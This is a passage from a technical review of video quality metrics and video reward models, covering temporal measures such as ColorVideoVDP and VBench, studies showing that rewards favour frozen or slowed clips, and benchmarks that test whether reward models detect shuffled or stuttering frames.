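*ColorVideoVDP* (Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues, 2024) takes a newer approach, a full-reference metric that models what the eye can detect at different rates of change. The metric first converts pixel values into the light that a particular screen emits. It then separates brightness from colour and splits brightness into a sustained channel, which keeps slow changes and steady patterns, and a transient channel, which keeps faster changes. Colour gets only sustained channels, because viewers are less sensitive to rapid colour flicker.

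The filters for these channels cover 250 milliseconds, or about eight frames at 30 frames per second. On the flickering grey wall, the sustained channel largely smooths the values 118 and 122 into a steady 120, the same as the original. The transient channel responds to the alternation, which the original lacks, so the metric registers a difference. For the wall that stays at 122, the slight difference from the original appears in the sustained channel.

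Next, the metric divides each channel into coarse and fine patterns and multiplies their contrast by the eye's sensitivity to them. It computes the visible difference as

$$D = \frac{|C_{\text{test}} - C_{\text{ref}}|^p}{1 + C_{\text{mask}}},$$

where $C_{\text{test}}$ and $C_{\text{ref}}$ are the adjusted contrasts in the two videos. $C_{\text{mask}}$ grows with nearby contrast that both videos share, so the same error counts for less in a busy texture than on a smooth wall. After combining the differences within each frame, the metric pools the frames by taking the root of their mean square. The final scale runs down from 10 for identical videos, and a drop of one point means that 75% of viewers would prefer the better version in a direct comparison.

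The metric ignores the order of frames when it pools their values, but the temporal filtering still has an effect because each value already reflects the surrounding frames. The metric can't detect patterns among those values, such as whether visible faults come in one burst or recur throughout the clip. It registers a 30-second drift in brightness as a growing difference from the original, but counts it as an error in each moment rather than as a change.

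Mantiuk and colleagues also left out eye movements. When viewers follow a moving ball, its image stays fairly still on the retina, but the metric's filters are fixed at points on the screen, so the ball passes through them quickly. The metric may therefore underestimate damage on the object people are watching.

### Faults that outlast the window

None of these measures could detect that a broken cup is whole again 40 seconds later unless they had an original in which it stays broken. Detecting this without an original requires some record of the objects in the scene. *World Consistency Score* (Rakheja, Ashdhir and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining four measures for generated video, with weights learned from people's preferences: whether objects persist, whether their relative positions stay plausible, whether events have causes, and how much the picture flickers.

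To measure persistence, a tracking program records whether each object is visible in each frame. An object's score is the share of frames after its first appearance in which it is visible, and these scores are averaged over all objects. A cup that vanishes halfway through gets 0.5, and so does a cup that appears only in every other frame, because the formula counts visible frames but ignores their order. The cup that repairs itself gets a perfect 1 because it stays visible throughout, and only the measure of causes could penalise it. Rakheja and colleagues suggest exempting objects that leave the frame or pass behind something, which makes the score depend on how well the tracker recognises such cases. Their paper describes the metric and a plan for testing it, but contains no test results.

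### Whether temporal measures predict ratings better

Seshadrinathan and Bovik tested hysteresis pooling on the 150 videos of the LIVE database. On those videos, the temporal part of MOVIE predicted ratings better than the spatial part (0.806 against 0.727 with a plain mean) and slightly better than the two parts combined.

This is weaker evidence for temporal measurement than it first appears. With 150 clips, the rough 95% intervals overlap, at 0.74 to 0.86 for the temporal part and 0.64 to 0.79 for the spatial part. The difference is more reliable than the overlap implies because both parts were tested on the same clips, but those clips come from only ten scenes. Hysteresis pooling shrinks the gap to 0.014, so much of the temporal part's advantage may come from how its scores behave over time when pooled with a plain mean. The spatial part also isn't a pure frame score, because its filters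 span several frames.

An earlier and much larger test, the VQEG validation of 2000, found no advantage. PSNR did about as well as most of the nine models, although several of them took account of time. One model, from the Japanese broadcaster NHK and Mitsubishi Electric, used filters in space and time, and NTIA's measured changes between successive frames. Depending on the criterion, seven or eight of the nine were statistically equivalent. The abstract of *Video Quality Experts Group*, by Rohaly, Corriveau and colleagues, says eight or nine, presumably because it includes PSNR.

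"Statistically equivalent" here means that the test found no significant difference, and it had little power to find one. VQEG divided the clips into four groups by frame rate and quality range and based the significance tests on each model's results in those groups, so the tests had only four numbers per model for each criterion.

The choice of clips also favoured PSNR. VQEG excluded picture jitter, did not allow dropped frames and corrected any constant delay between the original and the processed video. These steps helped PSNR with alignment and removed faults that a temporal model might have detected better than PSNR. Some temporal damage remained because the test included transmission errors and low-bitrate systems that repeated pictures.

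VQEG has given two explanations that seem to conflict. The 2000 report suggested that the wide range of quality and distortions had been difficult for the specialised models, while PSNR did about as well as usual. Its later summary, *Full Reference Television Phase I (FRTV-I)*, says the data distinguished poorly between models because the range of quality was narrow. Both could be partly true, because the range was wide overall but VQEG split it into high-quality and low-quality tests and analysed them separately. Within a narrow range, clips differ less in quality, so noise in the ratings has more influence on their order.

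The ITU decided after this test that none of the models was accurate enough to standardise. After a second test in 2003, the ITU accepted four full-reference models, according to VQEG's *Full Reference Television Phase II (FRTV-II)*. Seshadrinathan and Bovik (2009) later reported that MOVIE matched or outperformed existing metrics on the data from the first test. But VQEG warns against comparing models trained on those data with the original entries, whose developers had not seen most of the clips. Developers who didn't train their model on the data could still check their choices against the published ratings.

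### How a test can hide the difference

A simple model shows how good a frame-only metric can look when clips differ little in temporal quality, or when spatial and temporal damage occur together. Suppose a viewer's rating is the sum of frame quality and temporal quality, which vary between clips with standard deviations $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_T$ and have a correlation of $c$ with each other. A metric that measures frame quality perfectly and ignores time then has a linear correlation with the ratings of

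$$\frac{\sigma_F + c\,\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2c\,\sigma_F\sigma_T}}.$$

If the two kinds of quality vary equally and independently, the result is 0.71. It rises to 0.95 if temporal quality accounts for only a tenth of the variation in ratings, or if temporal quality varies as much as frame quality and the two are correlated at 0.8. In the last case, the metric looks excellent even though the clips may flicker heavily.

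Sun, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Video Quality Datasets via Design of Minimalistic Video Quality Models*, looked for this problem in eight datasets of real videos. They built a simple no-reference model that takes one frame per second, scores each with an image-recognition network and averages the scores. In a 30-frame-per-second video, it skips 29 of every 30 frames, so it can't detect flicker between consecutive frames. A second version adds motion features from a network that was trained to recognise human actions and processes 32 frames at a time. They trained both versions on each dataset's ratings and tested them on held-out videos. The table gives the rank correlations.

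| Dataset | Frames only | With motion features |
|---|---:|---:|
| CVD2014, nearly still cameras | 0.867 | 0.852 |
| YouTube-UGC, YouTube uploads | 0.822 | 0.810 |
| LSVQ, internet videos | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| LIVE-YT-Gaming, video games | 0.800 | 0.826 |
| KoNViD-1k, Flickr videos | 0.764 | 0.797 |
| LIVE-Qualcomm, smartphone videos | 0.651 | 0.693 |
| LIVE-VQC, mobile videos | 0.653 | 0.752 |
| LBVD, live broadcasts | 0.704 | about 0.88 |

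On CVD2014, the frame-only version beat all but one of the established models that Sun and colleagues tested. Motion features made the biggest difference on LBVD, where videos stall and jitter, and on LIVE-VQC, where cameras shake. Tu and colleagues compared pooling rules on the same Flickr and mobile sets, and the mobile set again depended more on what happens over time.

A small gain from motion features doesn't prove that a dataset has few temporal defects. Sun and colleagues took their motion features from a network trained for a different task and didn't adjust it to judge quality, so better features might have helped more. Their frame-only results are stronger evidence, because a model that sees only one frame per second still reaches 0.867, and that leaves little that temporal defects could explain.

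The defects in LIVE-Qualcomm appear to be correlated. The dataset includes shaky videos, yet first training the frame-only version on ratings of photographs raised its result from 0.651 to 0.762, more than adding motion features did. Sun and colleagues then trained the version with motion features on LSVQ, where most faults are spatial, and tested it on the other datasets. It scored 0.826 on the Flickr videos but only 0.533 on LIVE-Qualcomm and 0.674 on LBVD. A model can thus learn to rely on blur that accompanies shaking in one collection and fail on another where the two don't occur together.

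Frame-only models can also penalise videos that look fine. Sun and colleagues point out that a fast-moving object may be blurred in a paused frame but look normal in playback.

Mantiuk and colleagues also found that the results depended on the test material. Removing ColorVideoVDP's transient channel barely changed its overall results, because the channel helped only on videos with temporal distortions. Their own dataset contains many such distortions, including colour patterns that shift as if the viewer's eye were moving behind a headset lens. For this dataset, 77 people compared pairs of videos drawn from 336 distorted versions of 14 scenes. When the researchers replaced this dataset in training with a set of compressed videos, the metric's predictions got worse.

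A fairer test of temporal measures would keep frame quality roughly constant and vary the timing, much as Mantel and colleagues did with their two filters. The clips on which Zsoldos found sharp disagreement between VMAF and MOVIE would suit such a test. The group with irregular motion also stood out on ST-RRED, another temporal metric. Raising the H.264 bitrate from 2 to 8 megabits per second removed over 30% of the MOVIE distortion in the group with the most motion, but less than 10% in the irregular group. Zsoldos takes this to mean that the encoder used the extra bits to sharpen frames without making the motion steadier. Viewers have not yet rated these clips, so the two temporal metrics may overstate the distortion in moving water and crowds.

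## Why measures of consistency can favour a frozen video

A frozen clip, which repeats one picture throughout, gets a perfect score on the flicker measure that compares neighbouring frames and on several of the consistency measures that evaluators use on generated video. But the clip has failed if the prompt asked for a woman walking across a room.

### Four properties of motion

People tend to use the word "consistency" for four different properties: how similar adjacent frames are, how smooth the motion is, how much motion there is, and whether the motion is correct for the scene and the prompt. If the woman glides across the floor without moving her legs, adjacent frames are similar and there is plenty of smooth motion, but the motion is wrong. A completely still shot of a mountain may match its prompt exactly.

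*VBench* scores most of these properties separately.

| Property | How VBench measures it | Result for a frozen clip |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of frames | Compares image features of each frame with those of the first and the previous frame | 1, the maximum |
| Smoothness of motion | Removes every second frame, has a program fill the gaps, and compares the result with the removed frames | About 1 |
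| Amount of motion ("dynamic degree") | Estimates optical flow and counts the share of videos that are not static | 0 |
| Correctness of motion | Only in part, by checking whether a recognition program finds the requested human action | Depends on the prompt |

For the similarity of a moving subject, the formula is

$$S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle d_1, d_t\rangle + \langle d_{t-1}, d_t\rangle\big),$$

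where $d_t$ is the list of features for frame $t$, scaled to length 1. In a frozen clip all the lists are the same, so every product is 1 and so is $S$. The smoothness test gives a similar result, because a program that fills the gap between two identical pictures should return the same picture.

VBench includes dynamic degree because some generators produced static videos even when the prompt described movement, which gave them an unfair advantage on the other temporal measures. Dynamic degree is crude because it only classifies each video as static or not, using the largest 5% of the optical flow values so that small moving objects register. A video with a shaking picture can therefore get the same classification as one that shows a person walking naturally.

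*Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) found that videos with more motion got lower scores for smoothness and consistency. Kendall's correlation, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was between −0.55 and −0.75 for motion and these scores. The paper concluded that generators can "cheat" by making slow videos, and proposed sorting videos into 12 bands by amount of motion and first averaging quality within each band. But generators also make more visible mistakes when things move fast, so slow videos may deserve some of their higher scores. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to remove motion from a clip and leave everything else unchanged.

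### The motion ladder

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with edited videos in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*. An editing model might change the colour of a walking person's coat, and the person should keep walking. From each edited video, the researchers made three altered versions of the same length. One shows every second frame twice, another shows every fourth frame four times, and the last repeats the opening frame throughout. The researchers call the original and its altered versions a motion ladder.

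They built ladders from 120 edits by eight editing models in VE-Bench, a collection with human quality ratings, and scored them with a reward that combines fit to the instruction, preservation of the source video and temporal consistency. In 97% of cases, an altered version got the highest score. The table gives average scores for some other measures and the share of cases in which an altered version scored best.

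| Measure | Original | Every 2nd frame | Every 4th frame | Frozen | Altered version best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warping error (lower is better) | 33.20 | 23.39 | 16.08 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Similarity of frame features | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
| VideoScore | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
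| VideoReward, text alignment | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |

VideoScore and VideoReward are reward models trained on human judgments. Their overall scores favour an altered version 80% and 76% of the time, close to the 75% expected from random choice, since three of the four candidates are altered. The models therefore show little ability to recognise the original, which is a milder failing than a strong preference for less motion. VideoReward's motion-quality score does show that preference. Its text-alignment score falls along the ladder, presumably because a frozen clip no longer shows the action in the text, and this drop partly offsets the motion-quality error in the overall score.

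Without its temporal part, the composite reward favoured an altered version in only 62% of cases. The general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.8 graded a separate set of ladders on a scale of 1 to 7. It gave the frozen clips an average of 3.71, compared with 5.29 for the originals, but it rated the two milder versions about as highly as the originals, at 5.38 and 5.29.

Warping error, the motion-compensated difference between neighbouring frames, falls even for the milder versions, even though their picture jumps. This would happen if the measure averages over neighbouring pairs of frames. When every second frame appears twice, half the pairs are identical and add almost nothing to the error, so the other half must average about 47 to produce an overall figure of 23.39. When every fourth frame appears four times, the quarter of pairs that differ must average about 64. Both are well above the original's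 33.20, so the jumps do raise the error between individual frames, but the average hides them. Giving more weight to the worst pairs would correct this for the milder versions. A frozen clip would still get a perfect score because it has no bad pairs.

Li and colleagues collected 500 votes from 25 raters on pairs of clips from 30 source videos. The raters saw the editing instruction and chose the clip that carried it out better. They preferred the original to the version with every second frame in 96% of votes, and to the version with every fourth frame in 98%. The composite reward matched the majority's choice on only 23% of the first set of pairs and 13% of the second.

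These votes are mainly evidence about smoothness. When a clip shows every second frame twice, a person in it still crosses the room in the same time, but in jumps, so the clip is jerky rather than slow. The researchers also made a version that moves five times more slowly, with blended frames to keep it smooth. The composite reward scored the original higher than this version in only 34% of cases, and VideoReward's motion-quality score did so in 11%. The raters did not judge the slowed clips, so it is less clear how much people mind the slowing.

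### Motion loss in training

Training on such a reward can make a generator produce videos with less motion. Li and colleagues adjusted the weights of UniVideo, a video editing model, to increase the composite reward. Motion fell by 28% on average, and by 61% in videos whose edits had real movement to begin with, while the match between video and text improved. When they instead kept the weights fixed and adjusted the random noise from which UniVideo generates a video, motion fell by 55%.

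The 61% figure seems to rest on very few videos. The researchers report that their own reward did better than the composite on every video in that group, and a one-sided sign test gave $p = 0.016$. That equals $(1/2)^6$, which implies six videos. The effect also depends on the generator. On eight videos made with another model, CogVideoX-2b, training on the composite increased motion by 19%, whereas VideoScore reduced it by 42% and an optical-flow reward reduced it by 88%.

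Best-of-N selection, which generates several edits and keeps the one with the highest score, did not reduce motion in a comparable way. It can only choose among clips that the model already makes, and these differed from the deliberately altered clips. The result would probably be worse with a generator that sometimes produces frozen clips, like those that led VBench to measure dynamic degree.

Other developers have reported the same loss of motion. In the *CoRe* training run described earlier, the subject's similarity across frames rose from 96.35 to 97.59 as the amount of motion fell by more than half. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for improving trained generators, lists the trade-off between stability and expressiveness among the field's open problems.

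Even a reward that scores frames one at a time can favour a frozen video. An average of frame scores can't exceed the score of the best frame, so repeating that frame for the whole clip always scores at least as well as the clip itself. In its *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), Meituan describes using HPSv3, a model of people's preferences among still images, and averaging its scores over all frames. When the video model exploited this reward, its videos tended towards stillness. A second HPSv3 reward averaged only the best 30% of frames, to avoid penalising changes in the scene, but repeating the best frame would still score at least as well. Meituan countered the tendency by adding a reward for motion quality.

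A reward with that name doesn't always help. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on several combinations of rewards. VideoAlign, which scores text alignment, visual quality and motion quality, is called VideoReward in the motion ladder study.

| Training reward | Dynamic degree | VBench overall score |
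|---|---:|---:|
| None | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign, with HPSv3 for visual quality | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| The same, plus a reward for optical flow | 75.00 | 84.13 |

Almost all motion disappeared in the second and third rows, although both rewards included a motion-quality score. This may be because that score rose as motion was removed, as the ladder results showed. Meituan also started from VideoAlign, but trained it further on its own labels and used greyscale video so that colour wouldn't influence the motion score. These changes may be why its version worked better.

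The third row also shows a problem with the overall score, which rose by more than 4 points while the videos nearly stopped moving. VBench detects the loss of motion through a separate measure, dynamic degree, but this is only one of seven measures in its quality score, so gains in the others can outweigh the drop and hide the defect, as they did here.

### Teaching a reward model to register lost motion

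Li and colleagues first tested what their own reward model, built on a large vision-language model, could already distinguish by training a simple linear classifier on its internal features. The classifier separated original clips from frozen ones with 96.2% accuracy, but its accuracy on either of the milder versions was only 52.9%, which is about chance. Further training on pairs of original and altered clips did not make the model better at recognising the version with every second frame. Other training data or a more complex classifier might have detected the milder changes, but the researchers decided to supply the missing information directly.

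They added the differences between neighbouring frames as a second input,

$$\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1} - x_t),$$

where $x_t$ holds the pixel values of frame $t$ and the tanh function limits the influence of very large changes. A frozen clip gives zeros throughout. When every second frame appears twice, the differences alternate between zero and a jump, a pattern that the model can learn to recognise.

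The model learns how to use this input from training pairs. Some pair an original edit with a version from the ladder, and the model learns to score the original higher. Others pair the original edit with fabricated motion, which the researchers made by randomly shifting each frame by up to 6 pixels and rotating it by up to 2 degrees. A third part of the training objective, the anchor, keeps the scores close to those of the earlier reward model, which was trained on about 7,700 edits that people had rated for quality.

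Leaving out one component at a time showed what each contributed.

| Version of the reward model | Recognises the original against every 2nd frame | Rejects fabricated motion | Rank correlation with human quality ratings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without fabricated motion in training | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

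On the VE-Bench ladders, the complete model always gave the original the highest score. This is not surprising, because the alterations were of the same types as in its training, although the editing models were new. On a harder test, with types of alteration absent from its training, it scored the original higher in 91% of cases when the middle 40% of the clip was frozen, and in 95% when the clip was slowed fivefold. Training UniVideo on this reward left motion almost unchanged (+1%) in the videos that had lost 61% of their motion under the composite.

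Ordinary tests of reward models can miss this problem, as the last column of the table shows. The composite reward had a rank correlation of 0.55 with people's quality ratings, almost the same as the repaired model's 0.57, yet it put an altered version first in 97% of the ladders. People had rated only unaltered edits, so a good correlation with their ratings was no evidence of how the reward would treat a frozen clip.

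### Why rewarding motion alone would fail too

A reward that increased with the amount of motion would favour shaking cameras and jittering objects. For example, the model trained without fabricated motion did little better than chance at rejecting random jitter. More motion is also not generally better. On the VE-Bench edits, people's quality ratings had a correlation of −0.09 with the amount of motion and +0.40 with a measure of how well the motion matched the source video.

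An edited video can be matched to its source, but a video generated from text has no source. Choi, Guo and colleagues restored movement by rewarding optical flow, and the overall score also improved. However, their reward and VBench both estimate flow with the same program, RAFT, so the generator was partly trained on what the test measures. The rise in dynamic degree is therefore weak evidence of better motion.

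Ban, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Stream4D*, tried to reward a natural amount of motion. They were responding to earlier rewards that reconstruct a video as one rigid 3D scene and penalise whatever doesn't fit. A running cat doesn't fit, so a generator can maximise such a reward by keeping everything except the camera still. They replaced the rigid reconstruction with one that allows objects to move, but still videos remained slightly easier to reconstruct. So they added a motion reward with three factors,

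$$R = e^{-(m - m_0)^2/2\sigma^2} \times \text{smoothness} \times \text{rigidity},$$

where $m$ is the amount of motion in the video's fastest-moving parts and $m_0$ is its median in videos from the untrained generator. The first factor falls if there is either too little or too much motion. Smoothness penalises jitter, and rigidity penalises neighbouring points that move in very different directions, as when an object tears or melts. Because the factors are multiplied, a jittery video can't make up for its jitter by moving the right amount.

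On ten-second videos, an AI judge scored this method 0.71 for preserving motion, compared with 0.50 and 0.31 for two methods based on rigid scenes. A single target $m_0$ is still a compromise because a car chase should contain more motion than a portrait.

Correctness is the hardest of the four properties to reward. Li and colleagues showed viewers clips whose first frame moved according to the optical flow of an unrelated video, so the motion was coherent but belonged to a different scene. Viewers preferred the original in every vote, while the repaired reward model agreed with the majority on 77% of the pairs. *MSBench* (2026), a test of videos with several shots, scores the amount of motion and physical plausibility separately. An AI judge rates plausibility from the whole video, and a subject that should move but stays frozen counts as a failure. The judge isn't given the script, so it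 has to infer from the video what should have moved.

### Preference labels that favour slow videos

The bias can also come from people. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators comparing two generated videos often choose a clean, slow one over a lively one with distorted limbs or flicker. This doesn't contradict the votes on the motion ladder, where the moving clip and its altered versions contained the same pictures, so raters didn't have to accept more visible errors to get more motion.

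Wu and colleagues measured the effect with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On prompts about people in action, ordinary DPO raised the smoothness score from 93.56 to 97.43 but lowered dynamic degree from 83.69 to 72.55.

Their alternative makes the two videos in a pair move alike. It adds different random noise to two copies of a real video and has the generator remove it. Both results keep the original's overall movement but differ in their details. Annotators then compare the two videos second by second. In more than 60% of the pairs, each video was better in some seconds, which a single label for the whole clip would have hidden.

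With matched pairs and one label per clip, dynamic degree was 79.95. With labels for each second, it was 84.73, and smoothness was 97.33, about the same as with ordinary DPO. The method used 10,000 labelled pairs instead of 30,000. In a separate test, the researchers combined each clip's labels into one by majority vote before training, and most of the improvement from the finer labels disappeared. The annotators' judgments were the same in both cases, so the benefit came from keeping the labels separate.

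The two videos in a matched pair have about the same amount of motion, which keeps annotators' preference for slow clips out of the training data. But the labels then contain almost no information about how much motion a video should have, so a generator trained on them doesn't learn that freezing is bad. Labels for single seconds also can't show a fault that depends on moments far apart, such as the broken cup that is later whole again.

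## What video reward models perceive of time

Even with ideal preference labels, a reward model can learn about timing only from the frames it receives. Most models sample a few frames at regular intervals and shrink them, often to about 450 pixels on each side. An image encoder converts each frame into lists of numbers, and a language model processes them together with the prompt. VideoReward then adds up its scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. Some other models write out their reasoning before rating the video. PickScore, designed for still images, scores each frame separately.

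*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists how many frames nine reward models take from a 5.1-second clip of 81 frames. PickScore takes 6, LiFT and two versions of UnifiedReward take 8, and VideoReward and VideoScore2 take 10. VisionReward takes 24, and two versions of VideoScore take 48.

Giving a reward model more frames can exceed the available memory or the model's input limit. VideoReward ran out of memory at 48 frames on an 80 GB GPU. With more than 16 frames, LiFT's input had no room left for the prompt, and the model gave every clip the top score.

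### Defects that fall between the samples

Ten frames from a five-second clip is two per second. If the video runs at 24 frames per second, the model receives every twelfth frame: 1, 13, 25 and so on. Suppose the grey wall has a brightness of 118 in odd-numbered frames and 122 in even-numbered ones. The brightness of frame $n$ is then $120 + 2(-1)^n$, and for samples that start at frame $s$,

$$120 + 2(-1)^{s+12k} = 120 + 2(-1)^s, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

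The result doesn't depend on $k$, so every sample has the same brightness, either 118 or 122, and the flicker is missing from the model's input. If every sample is 122, that input is identical to the input from the steady wall, so no training could teach the model to distinguish the flickering wall from the steady one.

The same happens to any flicker that repeats every 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 frames, because 12 is a multiple of all these numbers. Other flicker shows up at the wrong speed. A flicker that repeats every 5 frames, or 4.8 times a second, appears in the samples to repeat 0.8 times a second, and the model might mistake it for a change in the lighting. Sampling every eleventh frame would catch both brightness levels of the wall, but they would seem to alternate only about once a second.

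Brief faults can also fall between sampled frames. If a hand is malformed for 5 consecutive frames, a model that receives only every twelfth frame has a 42% chance of receiving one of those 5.

Ten frames half a second apart can still show the order of slower events, such as whether a person picks up a cup before or after sitting down. If a reward model gets that order wrong, the cause is more likely to be how it uses the frames than which frames it received.

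### Eight controlled changes

Ordinary preference pairs can't separate these causes, because two generated videos usually differ in sharpness, content and motion at once. Li and colleagues instead take one generated video and make a single aspect of it worse. They know the original is better, so nobody has to label the pairs. Their benchmark contains 1,000 pairs for each of eight changes.

The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the reward models and human raters preferred the intended version. Random choice would give 50%, and a tie counts as wrong.

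| Altered version | Best of nine models | Median model | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six segments of the clip in a different order | 60.8 | 47.7 | 100 |
| Only 8 to 12 frames kept, each held until the next | 71.6 | 39.8 | 93 |
| Motion regenerated between 8 or 12 original frames | 84.7 | 56.8 | 100 |
| One detail of the prompt changed or removed | 78.9 | 66.2 | 98 |
| 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | 80.5 | 76.8 | 84 |
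| Weaker generator, same first frame | 76.3 | 69.2 | 98 |
| Weaker generator | 89.6 | 82.4 | 98 |
| Weakest generator | 81.6 | 72.9 | 100 |

The models did worst on the two changes that reuse the original's frames. VideoReward was the best model on both and had the highest average over all eight changes, at 73.3%, compared with 96.4% for people. The human figures come from only 45 pairs per change, but the gap on shuffled segments is too large for sampling error to explain.

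Ties account for some of the lowest accuracies. LiFT was right on only 11.9% of the shuffled pairs, largely because it often gave both versions the same score. When its two scores differed, it was right 43.0% of the time. VideoReward almost never ties, so leaving out ties raises its accuracy only from 60.8% to 61.0%.

More worryingly, VideoScore v1.1 favored the stuttering version about 60% of the time when it had a preference, even though it takes 48 of the 81 frames and so receives many of the repeats in a clip with held frames. Other measures showed a similar preference for repeated pictures on the motion ladder.

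PickScore was right on 45.0% of the shuffled pairs. If it averaged its scores over every frame, it would give both videos in each pair the same score. It presumably avoids ties only because the six positions it samples contain different frames after the shuffle.

Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models, giving each eight frames per clip. GPT-4.1 was right on 58.9% of the shuffled pairs and Qwen3-VL-8B on 57.1%, so the weakness isn't limited to models trained as video reward models. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better.

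Some of the people's advantage may come from noticing the jumps where mismatched segments of a shuffled clip meet, which doesn't require working out the right order of events. A model that sees frames sampled half a second apart may miss these jumps, because the benchmark uses clips with a lot of motion for this test, and their sampled frames differ considerably anyway. The test therefore measures both sensitivity to sudden jumps and understanding of order. Playing clips backwards would remove the jumps and test order more directly.

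### A difference that raters saw only in playback

Li and colleagues used the clips with regenerated motion to check whether people were reacting to playback or to individual frames. Raters comparing the visual quality of whole videos preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference. They never preferred the original when they compared 17 matching pairs of single frames.

Li and colleagues then compared single frames from a larger set of 45 clips. For each clip, they chose the moment at which the two versions differed most, leaving out the original frames that both versions shared. Raters judged 41 of the pairs equal, and the other four split three to one. On the same kind of clip, raters who judged the motion of whole videos preferred the original every time. This is good evidence that people can see a clear fault in a video even when its single frames look as good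 as the original's.

PickScore was right on 68.3% of these pairs even though it scores frames separately, so the regenerated frames must contain some difference that affects its scores, even if raters didn't notice it. VideoReward's 84.7% accuracy may also depend partly on such differences, so it could overstate how well the model judges motion.

### More frames and existing benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested whether the models simply needed more frames by giving them 4, 8, 16, 32 or 48, up to each model's limit. Going from four frames to a model's maximum raised accuracy by an average of only 4.4 percentage points on held frames and 1.5 on shuffled segments.

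The averages combine very different results. On held frames, VideoReward improved by 24.6 points to 82.3%, and the two general-purpose models gained 18.9 and 16.2 points at their best frame counts. These gains make sense because denser samples contain more exact repeats. On shuffled segments, VideoReward improved from about chance to 66.1%, but the general-purpose models lost more than 6 points. Detecting a shuffle requires comparing frames that are far apart, and extra frames don't necessarily make that easier.

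High scores on existing benchmarks didn't predict success on shuffled segments either. Li and colleagues compared the nine models' ranking on shuffled segments with their rankings on five benchmarks, two of which test temporal understanding of video, and found rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.37. With nine models, a correlation is statistically significant only at about 0.7 or above, so a moderate relationship is still possible. One benchmark, VideoGen-RewardBench, did correlate with performance on held frames (0.73).

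The relationship is probably weak because the benchmarks largely reward recognising which generator made a video. Li and colleagues predicted people's choices on three of them from the names of the two generators alone. Their predictions were right 74% to 78% of the time, and more accurate than VideoReward's on all three. If one generator is usually better than another, a reward model can learn to recognise its style and score well without judging the motion.

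VideoReward shows signs of this shortcut. Compared with people's choices on a benchmark with four generators, it overrated the two in its training data and underrated the other two. Li and colleagues note that this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence.

### Training on altered clips

Li and colleagues write in their survey of training methods for video generators that reliable labels for temporal properties are scarce and expensive. Pairing a clip with an altered copy avoids this problem because the alteration determines the label. The *IsoVRBench* team made 160,000 such pairs and trained two reward models on them, one with no earlier training as a reward model and one that started from VideoReward.

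On new prompts, the two models were right on 84.9% and 89.5% of the shuffled pairs, and on held frames both reached at least 99%. They have the same architecture as VideoReward and also took two frames per second in training, so the samples must have contained enough information to detect most of these faults. A clip with only 8 to 12 different pictures will often produce the same picture twice among ten samples, but VideoReward apparently hadn't learned to treat that repetition as a fault.

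The test used the same eight kinds of change as the training, so it doesn't show how the models would handle other temporal defects. Results on benchmarks with human labels were mixed. The model that started from VideoReward beat it by 7.2 percentage points on VBench-2.0 and 2.6 on MJ-Bench-Video, but gained almost nothing on VideoGen-RewardBench and lost 1.7 points on GenAI-Bench.

Li and colleagues also trained a video generator with each reward model, and people preferred the videos made with either new model to those made with VideoReward. The generator trained with the new model that used no human preferences won 55.4% of its comparisons with the other two. The generator trained with the other new model won 51.2%, and the one trained with VideoReward won 43.3%.

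The overall VBench-2.0 score improved largely because consistency between camera views rose from about 31% to 70% with both new rewards. The improvement doesn't seem to come from videos getting events in the right order more often. On the benchmark's measure of motion order, the generator scored 19.9% before this training, 17.1% after training with VideoReward, and 17.7% and 13.8% after training with the new models. Motion order may not have improved because generators rarely produce anything like a shuffled clip, so a reward model that can spot one may be little help with the ordering mistakes that generators do make.

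Cao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *VQAThinker*, used altered clips to train a model that predicts viewers' ratings of ordinary videos. For each training video, they randomly chose one of six alterations:

- repeating a frame several times
- dropping frames
- shuffling the whole video
- shuffling frames within short windows
- reversing the video
- replacing frames with their neighbours to create jitter

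The model gets a bonus if its prediction for the original is accurate enough and earns at least as high a reward as its prediction for the altered version. The bonus is meant to make the model rate the altered version lower, but the formula doesn't require this. Suppose viewers rated the original 3.5. If the model predicts 3.5 for the original and 4.2 for a shuffled version, the second prediction earns a lower reward because it is further from 3.5. The model therefore gets the bonus even though it rated the shuffled video higher. It would also get the bonus for rating both at 3.5, because the formula accepts a tie.

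The bonus still slightly raised the rank correlation with viewers' ratings, from 0.849 to 0.855 on datasets similar to the training data and from 0.638 to 0.662 on less familiar ones. On a dataset that varies the frame rate from 24 to 120 frames per second, the correlation rose from 0.501 to 0.528. In testing, the model takes only 12 frames from each video, too few to measure the frame rate directly. It probably relies on traces such as blur, or on compression damage, which also varies in that dataset.

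### Image rewards on one frame or several

Developers can also apply a reward for still images to a video, and which frames they score affects how much the video moves. *Reward-Forcing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator that makes video in short chunks, each based on the previous ones. The generator first learned from a slower model, which gave it consistent motion but little fine texture. The researchers then trained it with ImageReward, which scores a single picture on how good it looks and how well it matches the prompt.

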